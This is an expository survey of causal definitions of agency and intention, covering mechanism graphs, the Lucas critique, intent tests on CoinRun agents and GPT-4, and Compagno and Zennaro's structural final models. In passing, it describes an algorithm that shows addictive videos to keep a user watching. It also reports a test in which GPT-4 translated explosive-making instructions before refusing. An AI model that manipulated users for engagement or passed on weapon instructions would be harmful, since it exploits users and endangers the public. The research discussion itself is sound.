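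In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) distinguish pre-policy from post-policy interventions by the order of calculation. The modeller makes a pre-policy intervention before working out what the agents will do, and a post-policy intervention afterwards. Dash found that, with controllers, finding the equilibrium first often gave the wrong result. In games, both orders are legitimate because they are used to answer different questions. Hammond and colleagues stress that the distinction depends on the information the agents have, not on when events happen in the game.

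### Policies that depend on one another

Hammond and colleagues extend influence diagrams to several agents and call the resulting models causal games. In their main example, half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. Each decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whom to hire. The firm can see a worker's education but not whether the worker is lazy.

A job is worth 5 to the worker. University reduces a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

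The firm's best hiring rule depends on who goes to university, and a worker's best choice depends on the hiring rule. The mechanism variables therefore form a loop, with an arrow from each policy to the other. The ordinary variables form no loop, because education comes before hiring.

A solution to this loop is a Nash equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response to the other. There are three kinds:

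| Who goes to university | Graduates hired | Others hired | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | any share | all | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | all | 80% | 4 |
| Everybody | all | at most 60% | 3.5 |

Several solutions were a defect in the thermostat models, because the equations were supposed to describe one state of a room. Hammond and colleagues accept that a game can have several equilibria and answer each question with a set of values. A modeller can then report the highest and lowest values, or check whether something holds in every equilibrium. Kenton and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming there is only one solution.

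Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university. If the firm knows this, it can no longer infer anything about a worker from their education. It gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 on average by rejecting one, so it hires everybody. A worker's average payoff is then 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. If the firm doesn't know about the lottery, it keeps its old rule, and the workers' average payoff can be anything from 1.75 to 4.25, depending on which equilibrium held before the lottery.

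*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the method to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions, as when one firm knows about the lottery and a rival doesn't.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the same point about economic policy in 1976. Economists had used past data to estimate how households and firms behave, and predicted the effects of new policies from those estimates. Lucas objected that people adapt their decision rules to the policy they live under, so a new policy changes those rules and the old estimates no longer apply.

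The classic example is the Phillips curve, a relationship in past data between high inflation and low unemployment. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. But if a government deliberately raises inflation, people come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, so the old relationship breaks down. In causal terms, economists had used a post-policy calculation for a pre-policy intervention.

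The critique still limits what economists can predict. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) admits that the critique applies to its own method for choosing policies. The usual reply, due to Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, is that people would take a long time to notice a small enough change in policy, and until they do, the post-policy answer is roughly right. This defence is reasonable for predictions about small, temporary changes in interest rates, but it doesn't help with the large reforms that governments most want advice about.

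*Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) also holds that the critique depends on whether people see an intervention as a disturbance within a stable system or as a reason to revise their own decision rules. Some models avoid the problem by assuming that policy affects people's decisions only through the path of interest rates they expect. In these models, a new policy rule and a series of policy surprises have the same effect if they lead people to expect the same path.

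Lucas's point also complicates Friedman's comparison of inflation before and after the mid-1980s. Firms that have come to expect stable prices may set their own prices differently, so the central bank's policy may not have been the only mechanism that changed.

### Can anyone carry out the test?

The discovery procedure needs interventions on mechanisms, which are often much harder than interventions on ordinary variables. An experimenter can easily put a mouse on the left-hand square, but will find it harder to change how the mouse's position depends on its choice and make sure the mouse knows about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the experiment can be done "in principle, and under some assumptions". They expect it to be most practical in software, where experiments are easy to run.

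Even in software, holding every other variable fixed takes a lot of work. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 90 ordered pairs to test, and each pair may need testing under up to 256 settings of the other eight. More efficient methods exist, but they need further assumptions.

Another difficulty is that the subject has to know about the change. Experimenters can tell a person that the floor has changed, but an animal has to find out by experience. If it doesn't adapt, it may not be an agent, or it may not have noticed the change. Failure to adapt is therefore weak evidence against agency unless the experimenters have some other sign that the animal noticed.

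To determine which variables count as mechanisms in repeated situations, Kenton and colleagues derive them from ordinary variables. Suppose a program chooses between slot machines twice, and its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, this dependence becomes a direct arrow from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the mechanism variables of the two rounds then gives a graph like the mouse's, so an arrow between mechanisms can summarize learning from experience.

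This works if policies change only between rounds. People can change a policy mid-round after a single surprise, which makes the distinction between ordinary variables and mechanisms less clear.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that approaches like that of Kenton and colleagues model agents from outside and don't explain the causal processes that produce their behaviour. This is partly right, because an arrow from the floor to the policy shows that the mouse responds to the ice but not how its brain produces that response. But because the arrow is based on interventions, it is a causal claim rather than just a convenient way of predicting behaviour, and further experiments can refute it.

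### Which variables to include

Whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on what else is in the model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the graph B → T → C, where B is a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, T is the finished thermometer and C is whether its readings are correct. If all three are in the model, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision, the thermometer a chance variable and correctness a utility. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because its makers would have produced a different one if people measured temperature on another scale. Without correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer chose the blueprint to obtain it.

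In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causal variables determine the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

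The thermometer example supports a weaker conclusion. In all three models, somebody makes a thermometer for a purpose, and the models differ only in how much of the process they include. Some modelling choices do make the agent disappear, such as modelling the mouse with only U. But that model leaves out everything the mouse does, so it is hardly a rival description.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a condition for two descriptions at different levels of detail to be compatible. Suppose we intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into the terms of the simpler one. We should get the same result if we translate the intervention first and apply it to the simpler model. If this holds for every intervention we can translate, the simpler model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one.

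Jørgensen and colleagues use this condition to solve a puzzle about a common kind of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's objective is a high prediction and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither is trying to obtain the reward, yet the program as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a simpler diagram with a single reward-seeking agent was also accurate, but gave no argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this diagram is a valid abstraction and that its single agent chooses the best action for obtaining reward.

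Jørgensen and colleagues also address the objection that anything can be an agent if we choose its goal freely. A rock behaves perfectly rationally if its utility is the same whatever happens. Describing the rock this way leads to no false predictions, but it doesn't help us predict what the rock will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They prove that, under certain conditions on the abstraction, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member's mechanism responds to any other mechanism.

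In a simulation, they tested whether countries behave like single agents. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total voted on how much to pollute, and interventions changed the citizens' preferences. A model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels, and the baseline prediction was that nothing would change:

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
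|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for their effect on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent therefore works well with the first two methods and does worse than the baseline with the third. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows that a choice of variables can fail a test. This is evidence that the choice isn't arbitrary, although more than one choice may pass.

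### The mouse and its training

Suppose engineers train a program to play the mouse's part with p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, and then freeze its policy. If somebody moves the cheese to the left, the program still goes right and its success rate falls to 30%. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the frozen program is an agent only when considered together with its training process, because retraining it with the cheese on the left would produce a different policy. Similarly, a wall thermostat is an agent only when considered together with its designer. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them.

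If the creation process counts, the definition is broad. Beretta's virus, which evolves to escape a vaccine, adapts when the conditions that help it spread change. No single virus particle adapts, but the evolving population does, so it appears to qualify as an agent. Someone who reserves the word for things with beliefs and desires will find this too generous. They may also find the definition too strict about the frozen program, which can chase cheese competently as long as conditions stay as they were in training.

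The verdict on a frozen program also depends on the choice of variables. Engineers could train the program on many floors and cheese positions and give it sensors for both, so that it would go left or right as the situation required even after they froze it. If p and q are ordinary variables that the program observes, its policy never changes, but if they are mechanisms, its policy changes whenever they do. Abel and colleagues make the same point about adaptation in general. A rule that turns inputs into actions can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer chooses to count.

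## A smoker who wants the pleasure and not the tar

The mouse cared about one effect of its move, the cheese. Most actions have several effects, and agents usually act for the sake of only some of them. Compagno and Zennaro illustrate this with smoking (S), which causes pleasure (P) and deposits of tar in the lungs (D):

P ← S → D

Here smoking causes the damage, unlike in Fisher's story about the gene. The intervention do(S = 1) produces both pleasure and tar, and we can't tell from the graph or the functions which is the reason for smoking.

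We can see the difference between pleasure and tar by imagining each effect removed. If cigarettes no longer gave pleasure, Compagno writes, the smoker would quit, but if they no longer damaged the lungs, the smoker would keep smoking. So pleasure is an intended effect, and tar is a side effect that the smoker foresees and accepts.

### What would make the smoker stop

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a test of this kind in *Intention* (1957). In a passage that Compagno quotes, she gives two ways to contradict someone's intention. We can tell them that the result won't happen even if they act, or that it will happen whether they act or not.

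A smoker who wants pleasure has no reason to light a cigarette without nicotine, or to light an ordinary one if a nicotine patch already gives them the same pleasure. But they will still smoke if they learn that a filter removes all the tar, or that polluted air would leave the same amount of tar in their lungs anyway.

Anscombe held that calling an action intentional means describing it in a certain form, typically with the words "in order to", rather than identifying a separate mental event that causes the movement. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a person's reason for acting does cause the action. In his account, the reason consists of a favourable attitude towards something and a belief that the action will achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deep opposition between theories that explain action by a mental state of intending and theories that don't.

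Davidson's main argument is that people can have a reason and not act on it. Suppose a smoker enjoys cigarettes and also wants to get out of a dull meeting. If they go outside only to escape the meeting, they have both reasons but act on one. Davidson explains this by saying that only the desire to escape caused them to go.

The best-known difficulty for this view is Davidson's own example. A climber wants to save himself and believes he could do so by letting go of a rope that holds his companion. This wish and belief upset him so much that he loses his grip. They caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. Davidson therefore required reasons to cause actions "in the right way", which is hard to define. Compagno treats such cases as outliers that a predictive model should ignore. That is reasonable for someone studying thousands of smokers, but not for a court judging one climber.

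Compagno also argues that intentions can't be causes, because a cause brings about all its effects and can't select some of them. This doesn't refute Davidson. A desire for pleasure can cause somebody to smoke, and smoking can then cause both pleasure and tar. The desire's content singles out pleasure, so no cause has to select among its effects.

### Comparing the alternatives

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume an agent who maximises expected utility. The agent assigns probabilities to possible causal models and noise values, and a utility to each complete outcome. To test whether the agent acts in order to affect a variable, we hold that variable at the value the action would give it. If some alternative action is then at least as good as the original one, the agent was acting to affect the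 variable.

Suppose that the pleasure is worth 10 to the smoker, the tar −4 and the price of the cigarette −1:

| | Smoking | Not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing guaranteed | 5 | 0 |
| Pleasure guaranteed | 5 | 10 |
| Tar guaranteed | 5 | −4 |
| Both guaranteed | 5 | 6 |

If the pleasure were guaranteed, the smoker would do better by not smoking, so they smoke to affect their pleasure. If the tar were guaranteed, smoking would still be better. Guaranteeing both would also make not smoking better, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only sets with no superfluous variables, and the tar is superfluous here.

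The test uses sets of outcomes because people can have several sufficient reasons. If the smoker also gets company worth 10 from other smokers, smoking is worth 15. Guaranteeing only the pleasure or only the company makes not smoking worth 10, so neither passes the test alone. Guaranteeing both makes not smoking worth 20, so the smoker intends to affect both.

Under a further condition, the agent intends the value with the highest expected utility among those it thinks the action might produce. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the value the surgeon intends is survival, even if the patient dies.

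Which outcomes count as intended depends on the alternatives we consider. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man chooses a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both the money and the impression, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only the impression. Similarly, a smoker who could have chewed nicotine gum may smoke only for the company.

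Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the person and for the person's death, the agent intends the hit but not the death. If it has a variable only for the death, the agent intends the death. Likewise, if a model had a single variable for "smoke in the lungs" that included the tar, the smoker would intend the tar.

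A more serious problem arises when people smoke against their better judgement. Suppose the tar is worth −12, so that smoking is worth −3 overall, and the smoker agrees that quitting would be better but smokes anyway. Quitting is then better even if no variable's value is guaranteed, so by the definition the smoker doesn't intend to affect anything. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate definition of an intended action, even the smoking is unintentional. But such smokers still reach for the packet on purpose, and they do it for the pleasure.

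### Would the agent still act if the effect were guaranteed?

Ward and colleagues build on this definition using influence diagrams. They say an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good as the one it chose. This gives the same answers as before for the ordinary smoker, but the two definitions differ when the outcome also depends on chance.

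Suppose that on one day in five the smoker would feel just as good without a cigarette, but can't tell in advance which days these are. Not smoking is then worth 2 on average, and smoking is still worth 5. Guaranteeing the pleasure on the other four days makes not smoking worth 10, while guaranteeing it on the fifth changes nothing, because the pleasure would have come anyway. So the smoker intentionally causes the pleasure on four days out of five.

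Ward and colleagues use a similar case against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. An algorithm shows addictive videos to keep a user watching. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends only this outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that under their own definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, which rules out such results.

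The definition of intention also has a behavioural version, which requires no knowledge of the agent's utilities. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. The two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and breaks ties in a suitable way. The behavioural version also handles the reluctant smoker, who would put down the cigarette if a patch supplied the pleasure.

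But a change of policy can be misleading. Suppose not smoking is worth 0, five cigarettes a day are worth 8 in pleasure minus 2 in tar, and twenty are worth 12 minus 8. The smoker chooses five. If they were certain to get the tar of five cigarettes however many they smoked, they would switch to twenty, which would now be worth 12 minus 2. So the tar passes the behavioural test for intention. The only sensible reading is that the smoker intends to get no more than five cigarettes' worth of tar. The tar is unintended again if the only alternative we consider is not smoking, but we can't restrict the alternatives in the behavioural version.

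English law can treat even an unwelcome side effect as intended. Ashton (2021), who proposed definitions of intent for algorithms, discusses a Law Commission text on "oblique intent". It covers a result that isn't someone's purpose but that they know would occur in the ordinary course of events if they achieved their purpose. For example, someone who blows up a plane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths. By this standard, a smoker who is sure they will get the tar intends it. The Model Penal Code in the United States treats purpose and knowledge as separate levels of culpability. Ward and colleagues aim to define only the intent that involves wanting the result.

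### Testing learned systems

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to programs that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One program had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another program, trained with coins in many places, did not go to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. Strictly, the definition requires checking every smaller and larger set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is impractical.

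They also tested the language model GPT-4 by adding sentences to prompts. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Under the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple instead. The apple was a useful control because it showed that GPT-4 didn't stop at the mention of just any fruit.

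A third test shows why such a control is needed. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming the explosive may have revealed what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. A prompt that named the explosive without claiming that the user knew how to make it would help separate these effects from the effect of the guarantee.

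These are single exchanges chosen to demonstrate how the test works, so they don't show how reliable it is. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies the same definition to the design of algorithms, where an outcome counts as intended if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. The intention then seems to belong to the designer, as with the thermostat.

### Building an intentional intervention

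Compagno and Zennaro want to model agents without assuming that they are rational. Their operator, the intentional intervention, turns an SCM of the untouched system into a larger model that includes the agent's action. For a smoker who responds to pleasure, the construction has four steps:

1. Start with the model in which no agent acts. Smoking happens at random, and pleasure and tar follow from it.
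2. Add a second copy of the variables, S\*, P\* and D\*, with the same functions and the same noise.
3. In the second copy, replace the mechanism of smoking with a rule f that takes the pleasure from the first copy as its input, so that S\* = f(P).
4. Calculate P\* and D\* from S\* in the usual way.

They write the operation do⋆(S\* = f(P)) and call the result a structural final model (SFM). Leaving out the noise, which also joins the copies, it looks like this:

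```
without the agent:    D   ←   S   →   P
                                      │
                              ┌───────┘
                              ↓
with the agent:       D*  ←   S*  →   P*
```

The two copies swap the roles they have in an ordinary twin model. Researchers observe the second copy, and the first represents what would have happened without the agent. The model therefore contains the counterfactual element that von Wright found in action.

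Compagno and Zennaro prove that an SFM has no loops if the original model has none. Every arrow between the copies leads from the untouched system to the one the agent has acted on, so no path can lead back. They also show that the ordinary intervention do(S = 1) is a limiting case, in which the rule has no input and always gives 1.

They first assume that the agent knows the true causal graph, but the agent needs more than the graph to apply the rule. Somebody who knows only that the heater and the weather affect the temperature can't work out how cold the room would get. They also need the functions and some information about today's conditions, or another way to estimate the result.

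The second assumption, that the agent acts much faster than the background changes, justifies giving both copies the same noise. It is as reasonable for the pleasure of a cigarette as for the heater, but less so for tar, which builds up over many years while much else in the smoker's life changes.

### Finding the aim by experiment

Smoking brings both pleasure and tar, so watching people smoke doesn't reveal which they want. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, Compagno (2024) calls the reasons such inferences can fail "confounding effects" and proposes controlling for them by interfering with the effects.

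Sometimes the intervention happens naturally. Fires give both heat and light, but rooms are already warm in summer. If people don't light fires in summer, and at the same room temperature light them as often in bright rooms as in dark ones, they probably want the heat.

Compagno and Zennaro simulated the experiment for smoking. In the untouched model, smoking occurs half of the time, and the other equations are

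P = 1 + 0.5S + U_P
D = 0.3S + U_D

where both noise terms have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent smokes if P is above 1 and otherwise doesn't. By these equations, the agent smokes about 60% of the time. Setting tar to zero, do(D = 0), leaves the figure at 60%, while do(P = 0) reduces it to zero. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on pleasure and not on tar.

More generally, Compagno and Zennaro prove that in a simple fork, where an action has several separate effects, intervening on each effect in turn reveals which one the agent's rule uses. Their proof relies on the interventional definition of causation, by which the aim is the effect whose value makes a difference to the action when everything else stays the same. Davidson could accept all of this, because an experiment that shows pleasure making a difference to smoking gives no reason to deny that wanting pleasure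 causes people to smoke.

The result is harder to apply to causal chains. If nicotine causes the pleasure, removing the nicotine will also make the smoker quit, even though they want nicotine only as a means to pleasure. To tell means from ends, researchers would have to keep the pleasure constant and vary the nicotine. Compagno and Zennaro admit that their simplest procedure, which tests all combinations of effects, becomes impractical in large models.

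### Which way does the smoker want it?

The simulated smoker lights up when P is above 1, and P is the pleasure they would have had without acting. So this agent smokes when they would feel good anyway. The agent in the heater simulation does the opposite and heats the room when warmth would be lacking. The comparison below adds a smoker with the reversed rule, who smokes when P is below 1, and the smoker from the utility table, who wants pleasure and understands cigarettes:

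| What researchers fix | Utility maximiser | Simulated rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | smokes | smokes 60% of the time | smokes 40% of the time |
| Tar | smokes | 60% | 40% |
| No pleasure, whatever the smoker does | stops | stops | always smokes |
| Plenty of pleasure, whatever the smoker does | stops | always smokes | stops |

The last two rows test Anscombe's two ways of contradicting an intention. Both should stop someone who smokes for pleasure, but each rule passes only one of the two tests. The experiment correctly shows that both rules use pleasure, but it doesn't show whether the agent wants more or less of it.

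The difficulty is that the operator's input, P, captures only how the smoker would feel without a cigarette. Whether a cigarette is worth smoking also depends on how they would feel with it. If P is low, either a cigarette would help or nothing would, and these cases call for different actions. Heckerman and Shachter's mapping variable contains the missing information because it lists the result of every possible choice. If the rule f took a mapping as its input, the model would still have no loops, but the agent would have to know more.

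### The heater again

For the heater, the operator is do⋆(H\* = f(T)). The simulated agent turns the heater on only if the temperature would be below 0.5 without its intervention. Compagno and Zennaro drew 10,000 samples from each model and tested for independence with a threshold of 0.05. Weather and heater were independent in the untouched system but dependent once the agent acted.

We can check this by hand, since there are only four equally likely cases:

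| Weather | Heater if left alone | Temperature if left alone | Agent sets heater | Resulting temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | off | 0 | on | 1 |
| Cold | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| Warm | off | 1 | off | 1 |
| Warm | on | 2 | off | 1 |

The heater is on in half of the cold cases and in none of the warm ones, which gives a correlation of −0.58 between heater and weather. In 10,000 samples, nobody could miss it. (The appendix lists H\* and W\* as separated in the graph of the SFM. This must be a slip, because the paper's own proof traces an open path between them: H\* ← T ← W ← U_W → W\*.)

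Because of the second row, the room is cold a quarter of the time, as often as without the agent. The agent only stops the room from overheating.

Whether this agent is goal-directed, meaning it makes some state as probable as possible, depends on the aim. If the aim is to avoid being cold, the agent fails, because leaving the heater on all the time would achieve it. If the aim is a temperature of exactly 1, the agent does as well as a rule with its single input can. But the definition is easy to satisfy, since even an agent who never turns the heater on makes "heater off" as probable as possible.

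The simulation also differs from the behaviour it is meant to illustrate. Compagno and Zennaro write that people would not intervene if the room were already warm, but the simulated agent does intervene then, by setting the heater to "off". If the agent instead turned the heater on when the room would be cold, turned it off when the room would be too hot, and otherwise left it alone, the heater in the second row would stay on and the room would be comfortable in all four cases.

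This agent needs a rule with two inputs, the unattended temperature and the unattended state of the heater. The basic operator allows only one input, but Compagno and Zennaro mention multiple targets as a possible extension. The change looks straightforward, and it lets the model distinguish acting from letting things happen.

### Detecting agents in data

Compagno and Zennaro see a sign of an agent in a dependence that the graph rules out, like the one between the weather and the heater. They offer a proof for agents who control one of a collider's causes.

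The inference assumes that there is no hidden common cause. If a warm wind sometimes brings down power lines, the heater will tend to be off in warm weather even though nobody has touched it. Compagno and Zennaro rule this out by assuming independent noise, and leave models with hidden common causes to future work. In most real data, the assumption of independent noise will be much less certain than the dependence it is supposed to explain.

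Experiments can help. The explanations differ in what should happen to the heater in two experiments:

| Explanation | Warm the air around the house | Hold the room's temperature fixed and change the weather |
|---|---|---|
| Wind that cuts the power | no change | no change |
| Outdoor sensor wired to the heater | heater goes off | heater responds |
| Household that wants comfort | heater goes off | no change |

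The second experiment tests for an agent and for its aim at the same time. A household that cares about the temperature has no reason to respond to weather that doesn't affect the temperature. A thermostat would behave like the household in both experiments.

Agents can also escape detection. Compagno and Zennaro give the example of an agent who sets values at random, which breaks no independence, though it may change how often the heater is on. Another agent might do exactly what the system would have done by itself, and no test of the data could reveal that agent. Compagno and Zennaro compare this case with an old philosophical puzzle about the difference between an arm that falls and an arm that someone lowers at the same speed.

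Another exception is an agent who turns the heater on when the room would be either cold or too hot, and off when it would be comfortable. In the table of four cases, this agent sets the heater to on, off, off and on. The heater is on half the time in both cold and warm weather, so heater and weather are independent, and all the observed variables have the same distribution as without the agent. This behaviour is irrational, but Compagno and Zennaro explicitly allow irrational agents. Their proof shows that the agent opens a path between heater and weather, but an open path doesn't guarantee a dependence. To exclude this agent, they would need a faithfulness assumption, like the one that good control tends to violate.

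The smoker is harder to detect than the household because the fork P ← S → D implies only one independence, that pleasure and tar are unrelated once we know whether someone smokes. This still holds when the agent smokes in response to pleasure, so a researcher who tests the graph will find nothing wrong.

The agent does leave another trace. In the simulation without the agent, smoking raises pleasure by 0.5. With the agent, people smoke when they already feel good, and the average difference in pleasure between smoking and not smoking is about 2.1. A researcher who knew the true effect from a randomised trial would notice the discrepancy, but a hidden common cause of smoking and pleasure could also produce it.

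Compagno and Zennaro suggest that methods based on broken independences may be sound but incomplete, meaning that they can miss agents but won't report one that isn't there. This is true only if the graph is right and the data are unlimited. With a significance threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty will give a false alarm on average when nobody has intervened.

### Agents with the wrong model

Compagno and Zennaro accept that their assumption about the agent's knowledge suits only simple systems. They say a model of a more complex or disputed system has to include what the agent believes, and they refer to Halpern and Friedenberg's *Intents in Actions* (2025) for this. Beliefs matter because intended effects depend on how the agent sees the world.

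Ward and colleagues, like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, discuss Louis, who plans to kill his uncle. On the way to his uncle's house, Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the true model, hitting the pedestrian brings about what Louis wants, but in his own model the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he didn't intend to kill anyone at that moment.

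An experimenter can misread an agent's aim when the agent is mistaken about the means to it. Suppose a smoker believes that the tar causes the pleasure, so that their model is S → D → P. Offered cigarettes without tar, they stop smoking. A researcher who uses the true graph P ← S → D, and assumes that the smoker knows it, will conclude that the smoker's aim is lung damage. The smoker actually wants pleasure, and intends the tar only because they believe it leads to pleasure.

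Whether such a mistake lasts depends on what the agent observes. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, model agents who choose actions according to their causal beliefs and revise those beliefs when the results don't fit. In their example, a governor in colonial India pays a bounty for dead cobras. People breed cobras for the money, some escape, and the number of cobras rises. The governor's model can't explain the rise, so he learns that the model is wrong.

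Their other example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so the tribe never sees evidence against its belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which an agent takes the best action given its beliefs, and the results never force it to revise those beliefs.

The tribe's intention is clear to anyone who asks, but the structural final model can't represent it, because the operator requires the intended effect to be a descendant of the action in the true graph and no arrow runs from the ritual to the sunrise. Compagno makes a similar point about magical rites performed to stay healthy, where the intention would leave no trace in the data. The mistaken smoker is easier to correct. If they try one cigarette without tar and still enjoy it, they will have to change their model, and the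 researcher can then repeat the experiment. But a smoker who always refuses the tar-free cigarette because they expect no pleasure from it will remain in the same position as the tribe.
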